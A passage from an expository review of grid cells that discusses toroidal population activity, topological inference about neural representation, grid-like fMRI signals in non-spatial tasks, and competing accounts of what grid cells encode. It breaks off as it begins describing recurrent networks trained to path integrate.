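In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) applied this method to data from three rats with high-density probes in and around the medial entorhinal cortex. Across four recordings, they detected 7,671 cells and identified six grid modules, each with 66 to 189 grid cells. They set aside the grid cells that were also tuned to head direction, because a third angle would complicate the shape.

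To prepare the data, they smoothed each module's spikes into firing rates, dropped moments when an awake rat was moving slower than 2.5 centimetres per second, and kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity. They then used principal components analysis to reduce the activity to six dimensions, and picked 1,200 representative points from the densest parts of the cloud. There is a theoretical reason for using six dimensions, since each of the three waves needs two, like the eight-neuron ring. But the torus also showed up most clearly with this kind of reduction, so the choice was not made blind to the result.

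As a control, they shifted each cell's activity in time by a random amount, which destroys the coordination between cells but preserves each cell's own firing. They did this 1,000 times and prepared the shuffled data in the same way. If the preparation could produce a torus from uncoordinated cells, it should have done so here. While the rats foraged in a box 1.5 metres square, the activity of all six modules had one piece, two loops and one void that lasted longer than any in the shuffled data.

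The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the hexagonal patterns of single cells became distorted but the torus remained. Gardner and colleagues assigned each moment a pair of angles, one for each of the two loops, and found that most cells fired at a single place on the torus. A cell's preferred place moved by about 32° on average between the box and the track, compared with about 136° when they matched cells at random. This suggests that the distortion lies in how the floor maps onto the torus rather than in the torus itself.

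In five of the six modules, a cell's firing in the box also depended more closely on position on the torus than on the rat's position in the room. To keep the comparison fair, the torus angles were calculated without that cell's activity and with a torus fitted to data from the other environment.

The barcode indicated a torus in five of six modules in REM sleep and four of six in slow-wave sleep. One module without a detected torus had only 72 cells. In another, the torus appeared once the analysis was restricted to cells that fire in bursts. Cells kept roughly the same positions on the torus as when the rat was awake, which resembles the way the head-direction ring persists in sleep.

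Gardner and colleagues take this as evidence for a continuous attractor in two dimensions. In the rival feedforward models, grid cells build their pattern from inputs that are already tuned to places. These models can also produce a torus, but they don't explain why it would stay the same when place cells change how they fire together, as they do in sleep. The argument is strong, though feedforward mechanisms could still work alongside an attractor. As with the mouse's ring, nobody pushed the activity off the torus to see whether it came back.

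### A stricter test of the shape

A torus has one connected piece, two loops and one void, but these features do not prove that a shape is a torus. Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025) point out in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* that a sphere with two circles attached has them too. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* gives conditions that exclude such cases. If a surface is two-dimensional everywhere, has no edges or singular points, and is orientable, its holes determine its shape. The sphere with circles fails because the circles are one-dimensional. However, a noisy point cloud is not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

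Ivshina and colleagues therefore tested whether the two loops are related to the void as they are on a torus. They reanalysed Gardner's 27 datasets, each of which is one module in one condition. Counting bars had indicated a torus in 24 of them, and the stricter test confirmed 17. In two of the others, the bars looked like those of a torus, but the void appeared only after the longest loop had disappeared.

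Seven of the ten failures were in sleep, where the torus matters most for the attractor theory. Ivshina and colleagues suspect that the failures came from small numbers of cells, mixed populations or their own sampling, since they used only 500 points per dataset. Failing to confirm a torus is not evidence of some other shape. Because other shapes share the torus's barcode, Gardner and colleagues also calculated the angles between its axes. In waking, the axes met at 60°, as a hexagonal grid requires. Cells' positions on the torus also matched between waking and sleep, which would be hard to explain if the sleeping activity had a different shape. The case for the torus in sleep is still good, but it rests more on that match than on the barcodes.

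### The torus on a running wheel

Gardner's team had chosen its cells by their repeating firing patterns in the open box, so the analysis depended on the rat's position from the start. In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024) instead grouped cells by how strongly their activity was correlated over time, without using the animal's position, and then looked for a torus in each group.

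They applied this to existing recordings of mice running on a wheel with their heads held still. In one mouse, a group of 211 cells formed a torus both on the wheel and in an open box, and the cells kept the same places on it in both. A mouse on a wheel can only run forwards, but its activity can still cover the whole torus over a long enough run, because a straight line that crosses the lattice at an odd angle enters each new tile at a different point.

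Other mice ran on a wheel along a virtual track 4 metres long. One recording contained three groups of cells whose activity each formed a torus, and Hermansen and colleagues found 17 more such groups in the remaining 118 recordings. The torus and the cells' places on it were stable, but its alignment with the track sometimes drifted without any obvious cause. The alignment soon disappeared when the contrast of the visual cues was low, and the original alignment returned when the contrast was restored.

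In another test, the mice had to run twice as far to cover the same virtual distance. If the activity depended only on the mouse's place on the track, it should have travelled as far around the torus on each lap as before. If it depended only on running, it should have travelled twice as far. It travelled further than usual in 14 of 15 groups. Hermansen and colleagues conclude that both self-motion and vision affect the activity. A position on the torus could therefore represent a place on the virtual track or a distance run on the wheel, and the torus has the same shape in either case.

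## Whether the topology of activity shows what it represents

A shape's topology consists of the features that survive bending and stretching but not cutting or gluing, such as the number of loops. Head directions form a ring, and so does the activity of head-direction cells, so it is tempting to infer what the activity represents from its topology. For a topology T and a variable X, the inference runs:

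1. The population activity has topology T.
2. The possible values of X also have topology T.
3. The match is no accident.
4. So the activity represents X.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't guarantee the conclusion, because the weathercock's shadow could satisfy them without representing the wind. The premises might still make the conclusion probable.

### The argument from place cells

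Curto (2016), in *What can topology tell us about the neural code?*, explains how neural activity can reveal the topology of an animal's surroundings. Suppose a rat walks round a ring-shaped corridor, and the firing fields of three place cells each cover slightly more than a third of it. Each pair of cells fires together somewhere, but all three never fire at once. We can draw a dot for each cell, join the dots of cells that fire together, and fill in the triangle only if all three fire at once. Here the triangle stays empty, so the drawing has one loop, like the corridor. In a square room without obstacles, three fields that together covered the whole floor and overlapped in pairs would also all overlap somewhere, so the triangle would be filled.

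A theorem called the nerve lemma guarantees that this works for any number of cells if the fields together cover the whole space and every field and every overlap is a single piece without holes. An experimenter could then detect the loop in the corridor without knowing where any cell's field lies. But if two fields each cover just over half of the corridor, they overlap in two separate places. The activity shows only that the two cells sometimes fire together, so the drawing is a single line with no loop.

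Grid cells do not meet the lemma's conditions because each cell has many separate firing fields. Curto therefore considers only one repeating tile of the floor, with its opposite edges joined, and concludes that grid cells represent a torus and not the full environment. This changes X from position in the room, which does not have the topology of a torus, to position within a tile, which does. Revising a hypothesis this way is reasonable, but a match obtained by choosing X to fit the shape is not independent evidence for X.

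### Detecting a torus in noisy spikes

The first premise depends on how researchers analyse the spikes. Gardner's team compared each barcode with those from shuffled data, which gives a yes-or-no result. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (2025), di Sarra, Jha and Roudi instead scored each barcode from the open-box recordings from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled an idealised torus. They gave each module one score for its loops and another for its void.

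The scores varied widely. One module had a loop score of 0.75 when the analysis used only grid cells without head-direction tuning, but only about 0.25 when it also included grid cells with that tuning. On another day, the same module scored 0.64 with both types of cell.

The researchers then shifted every spike in time by a random amount. Shifts of about 100 milliseconds made little difference. Larger shifts destroyed the torus but hardly changed the hexagonal pattern in each cell's map. The typical shift at which the torus disappeared ranged from 103 to 484 milliseconds, depending on the module. Random shifts largely cancel out in a map because it averages over many visits to the same place, but the shape of the population activity depends on which cells fire together at each moment.

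Enough noise-free cells with hexagonal firing fields must produce a torus, but irregular firing can hide it. Di Sarra and colleagues simulated 75 unconnected cells that fired at random around rates set by hexagonal fields, and the barcodes seldom resembled those from real rats. They became much more similar when all the cells' rates rose and fell together at 4 and 8 cycles per second, rhythms that real grid cells also show.

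This is partly because the analysis keeps only the moments with the most activity. If the cells share a rhythm, these moments tend to be its peaks, when the pattern across cells is more regular; otherwise, they are often moments when some cells happen to fire extra spikes. The scores fell sharply when the researchers chose moments at random from the real recordings.

The simulated torus persisted when the firing fields moved by up to 10–15% of the grid spacing, and even when a square lattice replaced the hexagonal one. A toroidal barcode is therefore weak evidence that a code is specifically hexagonal. Because the simulated cells had no connections, di Sarra and colleagues think their results fit feedforward models better than a path-integrating attractor, though they do not exclude an attractor. They analysed only the open box, so their results do not address the best argument for an attractor,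 which is that the torus persists in sleep.

### The choice of cells

Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, tested persistent cohomology, which is closely related to persistent homology, on simulated cells, where they knew which shape to expect. They calculated how each cell would fire along the path of a real rat in a round enclosure 1.8 metres wide.

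| Simulated cells | Expected shape | When the method finds it reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cells from one module | Torus | With about 20 ideal cells, or about 80 with realistic spiking noise |
| The same, mixed with other cells that are not periodic | Torus | When the other cells number less than twice the grid cells |
| Grid cells and head-direction cells | Torus with three angles | When neither group greatly outnumbers the other |
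| Grid cells from two modules | Torus with four angles | When the enclosure is large compared with both grid spacings |

Adding cells usually helped, but if firing patterns were too irregular, each extra cell added more irregularity than information about the shape, so the method failed no matter how many cells there were. Kang and colleagues warn that real recordings may need considerably more cells than their simulations did.

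The mixed populations also raise a philosophical difficulty, because the shape depends on which cells are counted. Grid-cell activity forms a torus, head-direction activity forms a ring, and the two together form a three-dimensional torus. All three descriptions are correct, so the first premise is neither true nor false until someone specifies which cells make up the population. Burnston's question about how to divide population activity into vehicles therefore arises before the question of what the shape represents.

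Correlations between cells offer a partial answer, because they can group the cells without reference to behaviour. In one of Gardner's rats, Hermansen and colleagues used correlations to pick out 75 cells whose activity had three loops. One loop matched the rat's head direction, and the other two matched the axes of the grid pattern. The researchers still needed a record of the rat's movements to tell which loop was which.

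### From the shape of activity to the shape of the wiring

*Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* describes simulations in which the activity forms a torus although the connections do not. The third premise would be easier to defend if a torus in the activity implied one in the connections, because the match between activity and variable could then reflect how the brain had built the network. In the model, 225 cells tuned to places send input to 100 grid cells, which develop hexagonal firing patterns as a simulated animal explores a box. The simulations compared several ways of connecting the grid cells to one another, with 100 runs of each.

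The connections between grid cells affected the shape of their activity but did not need to have the same shape. The activity had the loops and void of a torus in 76 runs when the connections formed a torus, and in 82 when they formed only a ring. Connections in the form of a stripe with two loose ends also typically produced toroidal activity. Without any connections, the cells' patterns did not line up, and the activity formed a sheet with an edge.

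A second analysis came closer to recovering the wiring. It plotted one point for each cell, based on the cell's whole firing map, instead of one point for each place in the box. These points formed a ring in 86% of the runs with ring-shaped connections. The same simulated cells can give a torus or a ring, depending on whether each point represents a place or a cell.

The journal eLife assessed the support for the proposal as incomplete, partly because the study did not establish how far the model's dynamics are needed to produce the features of grid cells. The model also builds its grid patterns from inputs already tuned to places, so it does not show that ring-shaped connections could track a position in two dimensions by path integration. Even so, *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* shows that toroidal activity alone does not imply a toroidal network.

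### A ring with no known variable

Gonzalo Cogno, Obenhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, found a ring that matches no known variable in the region that contains grid cells. Mice with their heads held still could run or rest on a wheel in the dark for 30 or 60 minutes, without rewards. In 15 of 27 imaging sessions, the cells became active one after another in a repeating order. Plotted in two dimensions, each sequence went once round a ring. Each trip took between tens of seconds and minutes, but the duration varied little within a session. About 94% of the cells tended to be active at a particular stage of the trip.

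The ring is unlikely to represent direction, because the mice always faced the same way. It is also unlikely to represent distance, because the number of laps the mice completed on the wheel during one sequence ranged from 0 to 86. The sequences also continued while the mice stood still, for up to 258 seconds.

Gonzalo Cogno and colleagues suggest that the sequences might help the brain track time, coordinate different groups of cells, or act as a template for slow patterns elsewhere. In their simulation, an output neuron could learn a slow pattern from a sequence that was at least as slow, but not from a faster one. If the ring only coordinates cells, it may represent nothing, as a metronome can keep musicians together without representing anything about the music. An abstract from CRM (2025), a mathematics research centre in Barcelona, reports that the sequences also occur during free foraging,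 but with resets and interruptions. If the resets followed particular events, that would be a clue to what the ring tracks.

This case casts doubt on the third premise, because any repeating process can trace a ring in the activity, even without a circular variable outside the network. A ring attractor could produce these sequences, but so could a chain of cells that pass activity from one to the next.

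### Many variables with the same topology

The second premise is too easy to satisfy. Hour, hue and heading all have the topology of a ring:

| Position on the ring | Heading | Hour | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | North | Midnight | Red |
| 90° | East | 6 a.m. | Yellow-green |
| 180° | South | Noon | Cyan |
| 270° | West | 6 p.m. | Violet |

In every column, nearby positions on the ring correspond to nearby values, and a full trip round the ring returns the variable to its starting value. The ring's topology therefore doesn't show which variable it represents. The torus is ambiguous in the same way, since it could equally represent the hour together with the heading.

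Topology also ignores distance. If the hours from midnight to 6 a.m. took up nine tenths of the ring, it would still be a ring. A circuit that steers by comparing angles needs the missing information. Other systems may need it less, just as a passenger can use an underground map that distorts distances. Curto describes an experiment by Dabaghian and colleagues in which rats ran along a track with flexible joints. When the experimenters changed the angles of the track, the place fields moved with it and kept their order. Some researchers infer that place cells have a fundamentally topological code, while Curto thinks they also carry a good deal of geometric information.

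A ring's topology does not tell us which direction it represents, even if we know that it represents a direction. The cells in the parasubiculum whose signal alternates to the left and right of a rat's head also form a ring. In *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit* (2026), Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues report that this signal can track a moving target, as when rats chased food on a string. The head-direction cells in the thalamus and presubiculum kept following the head during this, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *The Brain's Searchlight* (2026). When nothing else is going on, the two rings are aligned.

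The chase alone could not rule out that the brain was simply preparing to turn the rat's body. The researchers therefore looked for moments when the food swung behind the rat, so the rat had to turn one way while the food kept moving the other way. The sweeps of grid-cell activity, which the parasubiculum's signal directs, followed the food. In another test, rats had to back out of a tunnel too narrow to turn round in. Just before they moved, the parasubiculum's signal turned 180° towards the exit while their heads still faced forwards.

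Researchers still debate what this second ring represents. In *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026), Edvard Moser says that it is tempting to call the sweeps attention, but that this would also require evidence that the animal ignores something else. Neil Burgess's team found that sweeps in place cells pointed towards a rat's goal even when raised platforms blocked the way. The direction of a target, the direction of attention and the direction of a planned movement would each form a ring, so only experiments in which these directions differ can show which one the activity represents.

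### What topology can rule out

The topology of activity constrains what it can represent if each value of a variable has its own state of activity, and small changes in either always go with small changes in the other. The set of values and the set of states must then have the same topology. Under these conditions, a ring cannot encode every position in a square room, or every direction in which a bird can point its beak, because those directions form a sphere. Not every code meets these conditions. A single grid module, for example, assigns the same state to many places. But when a code does meet them, many variables can be ruled out from the shape alone.

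This constraint is most useful when researchers find a shape without using behavioural labels and the shape stays the same across states, as the head-direction ring and the grid-cell torus do between waking and sleep. Hermansen and colleagues also found the head-direction ring in slow-wave sleep, where earlier methods had failed to detect it, so some failures to find a shape may be due to the analysis method.

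Topology can also point to a variable that nobody was looking for. Many cells in the visual cortex respond to the angle of a bar, and if the population encoded only that angle, its activity would form a ring. Curto cites an early analysis that found both stimulus-driven and spontaneous activity there to be consistent with a sphere. If that is right, the population encodes something besides the angle.

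*Using persistent homology to reveal hidden information in neural data* (2015) proposes a systematic way to search for such variables. The experimenter models how the cells respond to known variables, removes those contributions, and examines what is left. If a ring remains after removing the effect of position, the experimenter then looks for a circular variable, such as head direction.

### Decoding, use and intervention

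To identify the variable that neural activity represents, researchers have to compare the activity with something outside it. Kang and colleagues reconstructed a simulated rat's path from the torus, usually with an average error below 4 centimetres when there was no spiking noise. But they had to shift, rotate, reflect or rescale the reconstructed path to fit the true one, and they relied on general assumptions about how rats move. Comparing the activity with behaviour provides this missing information and can also distinguish variables with the same topology, if the experiment makes them vary separately.

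Successful decoding shows only that the activity covaries with the decoded variable, so it also matters whether anything downstream relies on that activity. *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour* reports that, in mice performing a location memory task, grid cells sometimes kept a fixed alignment with the task environment and sometimes encoded only the distance travelled. The fixed alignment was associated with success when the task required path integration.

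The alignment can even change during a trial. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* found that the grid pattern shifted to anchor to an object that mattered to the task. The same state of the torus could therefore represent a position relative to the room and later a position relative to the object, and a theory based only on the shape of the torus cannot distinguish the two.

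These links with behaviour are correlations, so the activity and the behaviour might share a cause. An intervention could test whether the mouse uses the activity as an estimate of its position. Suppose a mouse is about to run home in the dark, and researchers shift the activity of two of its grid modules, with spacings of 60 and 84 centimetres, as if the mouse were 12 centimetres further east. Along an east–west grid axis, that is a fifth of a cycle in the first module and a seventh in the second. If the mouse relies on these modules for its position, it should end up 12 centimetres west of home. If it still reaches home, there will be less reason to think that it uses the two tori to find its way, even though their topology is unchanged.

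## Grid-like activity for non-spatial variables

A torus can represent variables other than physical position, so researchers have asked whether grid cells also respond when an animal or a person moves through a non-physical space, such as a range of pitches or a set of bird shapes. If the same cells respond in both cases, it is harder to say that a state of the torus represents a place.

### Rats that control a sound

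Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017), in *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, recorded single neurons while rats used a joystick to raise the pitch of a tone. The tone started at 2 kilohertz when a rat pushed the joystick, and the rat earned water by releasing the joystick while the tone was between 15 and 22 kilohertz. The tone rose at different speeds across trials, so waiting for a fixed time did not work. The nine rats let go in the target range on about 71% of trials.

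About 51% of 1,164 cells in the medial entorhinal cortex changed their firing reliably during the sound task, as did 40% of 2,208 cells in the hippocampus. Many fired during one stretch of the trial, much as a place cell fires in one part of a track. While the rats foraged in a box, 105 of the entorhinal cells showed grid patterns, and 34% of these also changed their firing reliably during the sound task.

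When Aronov and colleagues played the sounds to rats that had no access to the joystick, fewer than 2% of hippocampal cells responded, compared with 31% of the same cells during the task. When a reward followed each sound, about 20% responded. The activity therefore seems to correspond more to progress towards something that matters to the rat than to pitch itself.

This is not enough to establish a grid code for sound. Pitch has only one dimension, and grid cells typically had between zero and three firing fields in the task, too few to test whether the fields formed a slice through a hexagonal lattice. Grid cells were also less likely to take part than other entorhinal cells, of which 47% took part. However, cells from modules with wider spacing in the box also tended to have wider fields in the sound task, which connects their activity in the two tasks.

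The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* points out that only 9.4% of the entorhinal cells and 5.5% of the hippocampal cells fired at a particular pitch, rather than more broadly or around actions such as pressing the joystick. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* raises the possibility that pitch is partly spatial anyway, because people implicitly associate higher tones with higher places, though rats may not.

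### People who imagine a changing bird

*Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes an experiment that Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens reported in 2016. It used a two-dimensional space defined by the lengths of a bird's legs and neck. A bird that changes shape follows a path through this space, and the ratio of the change in leg length to the change in neck length gives the path's direction. Participants first learned which Christmas symbols went with certain birds. Then, in a brain scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and chose a symbol to match the result.

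The scanner signal varied with the direction of the change and had six peaks around the circle. This pattern appeared in a set of regions much like those active in spatial navigation, and it was consistent between sessions more than a week apart.

The method comes from a 2010 study by Doeller, Barry and Burgess, in which 42 volunteers moved through a virtual landscape. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A voxel contains far too many neurons for the scanner to pick out a grid cell. But a hexagonal grid has three axes, as the magazine Discover explains, and a person can move either way along each, which makes six special directions. If activity is higher in those directions, the signal should be

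s(θ) = s₀ + A cos(6(θ − φ))

where θ is the direction of movement, φ the orientation of the grid, s₀ the average signal and A the size of the effect. If φ is 10°, the signal peaks at 10°, 70°, 130° and so on, and is lowest halfway between.

Researchers do not know φ in advance. Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues (2026), in *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals*, set out a standard way to estimate it:

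1. Split each scan into two halves.
2. In the first half, find the numbers β₁ and β₂ for which β₁ sin 6θ + β₂ cos 6θ best fits each voxel's signal. The voxel's orientation is arctan(β₁/β₂)/6. If β₁ is 0.87 and β₂ is 0.5, for example, the arctangent is 60° and the orientation is 10°.
3. Average the orientations across the entorhinal cortex, giving more weight to voxels with a stronger effect.
4. In the second half, test whether the signal rises and falls with cos(6(θ − φ)), using the φ from the first half.
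5. Repeat the analysis with 5 or 7 in place of 6, which should find nothing.

The fourth step needs fresh data because some value of φ will always fit best, even if the data are random noise. If there is only noise, that value has no tendency to fit the other half of the data.

Researchers have since applied such tests to many other spaces. *The hearing hippocampus* lists studies of imagined odours, social hierarchies and the meanings of written words. In *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space*, 38 people moved through a space whose dimensions were another person's competence and warmth. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, used a space of emotions with axes of pleasantness and arousal. They found six peaks in activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, whether changing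 faces or a series of phrases conveyed the emotions.

### From grid cells to a scanner signal

It is not obvious that grid cells would produce this signal. In the three-wave formula, the cells of a module differ only in where their waves peak. If their fields cover the floor evenly, the waves cancel when we add up the activity of all the cells. Total activity is then the same everywhere, so it cannot depend on the direction of movement.

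The six peaks must have another cause. In *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,024 grid cells to compare three possibilities.

| Possible cause | How it creates six peaks | Paths on which it works |
|---|---|---|
| Some grid cells are also tuned to direction | They prefer directions along the grid's axes | All the paths tested, if the tuning is narrow and well aligned |
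| Cells respond less after firing repeatedly | Movement along an axis crosses the fields of fewer cells more often, so those cells tire | Paths with long straight stretches |
| Cells close together in the brain have fields in similar places | A voxel behaves like a single grid cell | Straight paths that all start from one point |

Bin Khalid and colleagues consider the first explanation the best. If the second is right, the peaks lie 30° away from the grid's axes, because the cells adapt most along those axes. However, the first explanation doesn't require grid cells, since direction cells with preferences 60° apart would produce the same signal. That might explain why fMRI studies find six peaks in regions where recordings from rodents have shown few or no grid cells.

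People do not turn their heads when they imagine a changing bird, so the first explanation fits the bird result only if some cells are tuned to directions of change in bird space and those directions line up with a grid there.

The result also depends on how the experimenter scales the two axes. Suppose the signal peaks at 0°, 60° and 120° when a centimetre of neck counts as much as a centimetre of leg. If each centimetre of neck counts double, the peaks move to 0°, 74° and 106° and are no longer evenly spaced. A real six-fold signal would therefore reveal something about how the brain weighs neck length against leg length. An experiment could also miss a real grid by using the wrong scale. This is a bigger worry for competence and warmth, since they have no common unit.

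### Null results

*Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* tested for grid-like, six-fold symmetry in the brain activity of people moving through a space of vowel sounds and did not find it. The study recorded electrical activity from the scalp, which may not detect signals from deep in the brain well.

The results from Kransberg and colleagues are harder to dismiss because the team registered its hypotheses beforehand and used fMRI. They moved 110 people along fixed paths through a virtual room and asked them to remember where seven objects were. Neither side of the entorhinal cortex showed a six-fold signal, and the data were about seven to nine times more probable without such a signal than with one. Only 50.8% of voxels kept roughly the same orientation from one half of the scan to the other, against 50% expected by chance. The seven-fold control reached significance on the left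 side, but a Bayesian test was inconclusive, and the effect moved to the right side when the researchers smoothed the images. A 2024 study led by Newton also found no six-fold signal, using the same kind of task and a more powerful scanner.

Neither of these studies used a conceptual space. Participants also had no control over their movement, which may matter because grid patterns in rodents break down when an experimenter moves the animal. Kransberg and colleagues also note that their scans lasted only about 20 minutes, with three or four movements in each direction per run. Even so, these failures weaken the inference from six peaks to grid cells in every other study. If the measure can miss grid cells while people move through a virtual room, and can show six peaks without grid cells, then on its own it is weak evidence of what the cells do when someone imagines a bird.

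The location of the signal varies too. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space* found it in the entorhinal cortex but not in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where Ma and Kragel found theirs. The study of social space found consistent effects only for grid orientations taken from the right frontal pole and an anatomically defined entorhinal region, and most of those effects appeared at a looser statistical threshold. Testing more regions and thresholds makes a false positive more likely. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* argues that recordings from individual neurons, for instance in people with epilepsy who have implanted electrodes, would provide better confirmation.

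### Four accounts of what grid cells represent

The non-spatial findings have encouraged several alternatives to the view that grid cells represent physical position. They lead to different predictions:

| What grid activity represents | What we should find |
|---|---|
| Physical position | The pattern stays fixed to the surroundings, and non-spatial tasks engage it only through hidden spatial cues |
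| Position in any two-dimensional space | The same cells have hexagonal fields in a space of sounds or shapes |
| Displacement, or which state tends to follow which | Cells keep their order of firing along a path even if the pattern loses its alignment with the room |
| A remembered non-spatial attribute | Without feedback from the hippocampus, each cell responds to its attribute wherever the attribute occurs |

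The second account is the usual interpretation of the bird experiment, but neither that experiment nor Aronov's work with rats can confirm it. The bird experiment used fMRI, which does not show the firing fields of individual cells. Aronov's task varied only sound frequency, and a hexagonal pattern needs two dimensions.

*Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing is explained by a neural sequence code* defends a version of the third account, in which grid cells encode trajectories as sequences of activity. Such a code can track movement without a fixed point of reference, and it could also link events in memory. Other theories replace distance with the transitions that are possible between states. A wall between two places changes the transitions but not the straight-line distance, so theories based on distance and on transitions can make different predictions. Kransberg and colleagues cite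 a study in which barriers in a virtual environment gave people's brain signal four peaks instead of six, which seems to fit the transition theories better.

The fourth and most radical account, from *A memory model of rodent spatial navigation*, starts with a cell that responds to some attribute of the recording box, such as the hum of the electrical equipment. Because the hum is the same everywhere, it alone would not make the cell fire more in one place than another. But whenever the rat moves far enough from the places it remembers, its hippocampus stores a new memory of the hum at that spot. Keeping these memories equally distinct spreads them out in a hexagonal pattern. Whenever the rat returns to one of these spots, the place cell for that memory excites the hum cell, so the hum cell's firing also forms a hexagonal pattern. On this account, the grid cell represents the hum, and it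 looks spatial because experimenters use bare boxes in which only position varies.

The model predicts that two areas with different attributes will have separate grids. It also accounts for grid cells that respond to pitch, although Aronov and colleagues found such responses less often in grid cells than in neighbouring cells. The journal eLife called the supporting evidence solid but said the work would have more impact if experiments showed that grid cells encode specific non-spatial features. Sleep may be a difficulty for the model, whose hexagons depend on feedback from place cells. Gardner and colleagues found that the torus usually persists in sleep, even though place cells then fire in different combinations.

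### Distorted grids and the way home

In its simplest form, the first account does not fit recordings made outside bare boxes. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* reports recordings of 931 grid cells in 17 mice. In the homing task, each mouse left its home base, searched for a lever, pressed it and went home for food. A cell's firing maps had a typical correlation of 0.81 between two sessions of free foraging, but below 0.02 between foraging and the homing task, even with the lights on.

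Pairs of cells that fired together during foraging still did so during the task in darkness, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two conditions. On the way home in the dark, a cell's firing depended mainly on the mouse's distance from the lever, as the displacement account predicts. But "30 centimetres from the lever" also describes a physical position, so the result is stronger evidence against a single map of the room than against spatial content.

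Experiments on tracks give similar results. *Path integration maintains spatial periodicity of grid cell firing* reports that on a circular track most grid cells kept constant distances between their fields from lap to lap, largely regardless of the surroundings. In *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*, mice ran repeatedly along a 200-centimetre virtual track. Over whole sessions, 68 of 103 grid cells fired at fixed places on the track, and 32 fired at regular distances unrelated to the track. Suppose one of those 32 cells fires every 72.5 centimetres, with fields at 0, 72.5 and 145 centimetres on the first run. Its next field, at 217.5, is 17.5 centimetres into the second run. The cell's activity at any moment therefore does not show where on the track the mouse is, even though the cell measures distance accurately.

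In flying bats, the fields of grid cells keep some local order but form no global lattice, according to Weizmann USA, which supports the institute where the work took place. Theorists had expected a regular three-dimensional lattice. The argument that a module's activity repeats after each grid spacing requires a lattice, so it does not extend to flight. In a 2023 review, Ginosar and colleagues asked whether grid cells serve navigation at all, and suggested that the cells may measure nearby space, or space as it matters for action, instead of providing one metric for everywhere.

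There is better evidence that grid cells help with path integration in particular. *Task-anchored grid cell firing* describes an experiment in which researchers deleted NMDA receptors, which neurons need for some kinds of learning, from cells in and around the medial entorhinal cortex of young mice. This reduced the number of grid cells, with less effect on other spatial cells. The mice became worse at path integration but not at other spatial tasks. The deletion could also have changed the circuit in other ways, so the loss of grid cells may not fully explain the result. Inactivating a group of cells thought to include many grid cells had a broader effect, impairing learning with visual cues as well.

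In the virtual-track mice, the link between grid alignment and success has the same limit. It disappeared when a visible cue marked the reward, so the mice did not have to rely on path integration.

### Whether the content changes with the task

Suppose a grid cell fires at one place in a box and also at 8 kilohertz in the joystick task. Giving its activity the disjunctive content "this place or 8 kilohertz" would count too few cases as errors. A rat lost in the dark would count as representing the world accurately if an 8-kilohertz tone happened to be playing. The disjunctive content also would not help explain what the rat does, because no known consumer needs this either-or information.

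A second option is that the cells represent something abstract, such as a displacement of a certain size and direction in whatever space is relevant. This explains why one set of cells could be useful for several purposes, just as one ruler can measure a shelf or a map. But we can't use this content to predict where a mouse will run unless something also connects the displacement to the floor.

Shea's theory suggests a third possibility, that the content depends on the task. If a state helps the mouse get home because it corresponds to distance from the lever, it represents distance from the lever. In another task it may represent something else. The homing experiment supports this, since the pattern shifted to the lever without instruction from the experimenters, and its later drift in orientation predicted the mouse's path.

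The non-spatial experiments offer much less evidence that the brain uses these signals. Aronov and colleagues acknowledge that their rats could have recognised the target without representing the whole range of pitches. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, people quickly applied what they had learned to a rotated version of a task, but the six-fold signal in their parietal cortex took longer to rotate, so it cannot explain their early success. Ma and Kragel found that a separate distance-related signal predicted people's judgements of emotion from trial to trial, whereas the six-fold signal was independent of overt behaviour.

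Without evidence that the brain uses the activity, the experimenter may be supplying its content. Guest and Martin make this objection to theories of cognitive maps in general in *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?* They argue that researchers choose variables, find brain activity that correlates with them, and treat the correlation as a map without explaining who or what reads it. The bird experiment is open to this objection because the researchers chose the two axes and the scale. The homing experiment in mice addresses it better because the animals' paths suggest that something in the brain was using the activity.

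The abstract and task-dependent options are compatible. Grid cells could register a displacement while other signals determine the point it is measured from. A mouse might then misjudge how far it has walked since it left the lever, or it might judge that distance correctly and still miss home because it was mistaken about where the lever was.

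## Grid cells in networks trained to track position

Animal experiments can test what grid cells do, but they don't explain why the brain would use a hexagonal firing pattern to do it. Since 2018, researchers have looked for an explanation by training artificial neural networks to track position and checking whether grid cells appear. When they do, this could be taken as evidence that the brain's grid cells also exist to track position, and therefore represent it.

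### Training a network to path integrate

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Simulate an animal wandering around a square box 2.2 metres wide.
2. Give a recurrent network the animal's starting position, and then its velocity at each moment.
3. Compare the position that the network reports with the true one, and adjust the connections to reduce the error. Repeat this for many paths.
4. Fix the connections, and map where in the box each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) is active.
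5. Give each map a grid score, which is high if the map looks much the same after a rotation of 60°.

In the simplest networks, the hidden units follow the equation

g(t) = φ(W g(t−1) + V v(t))

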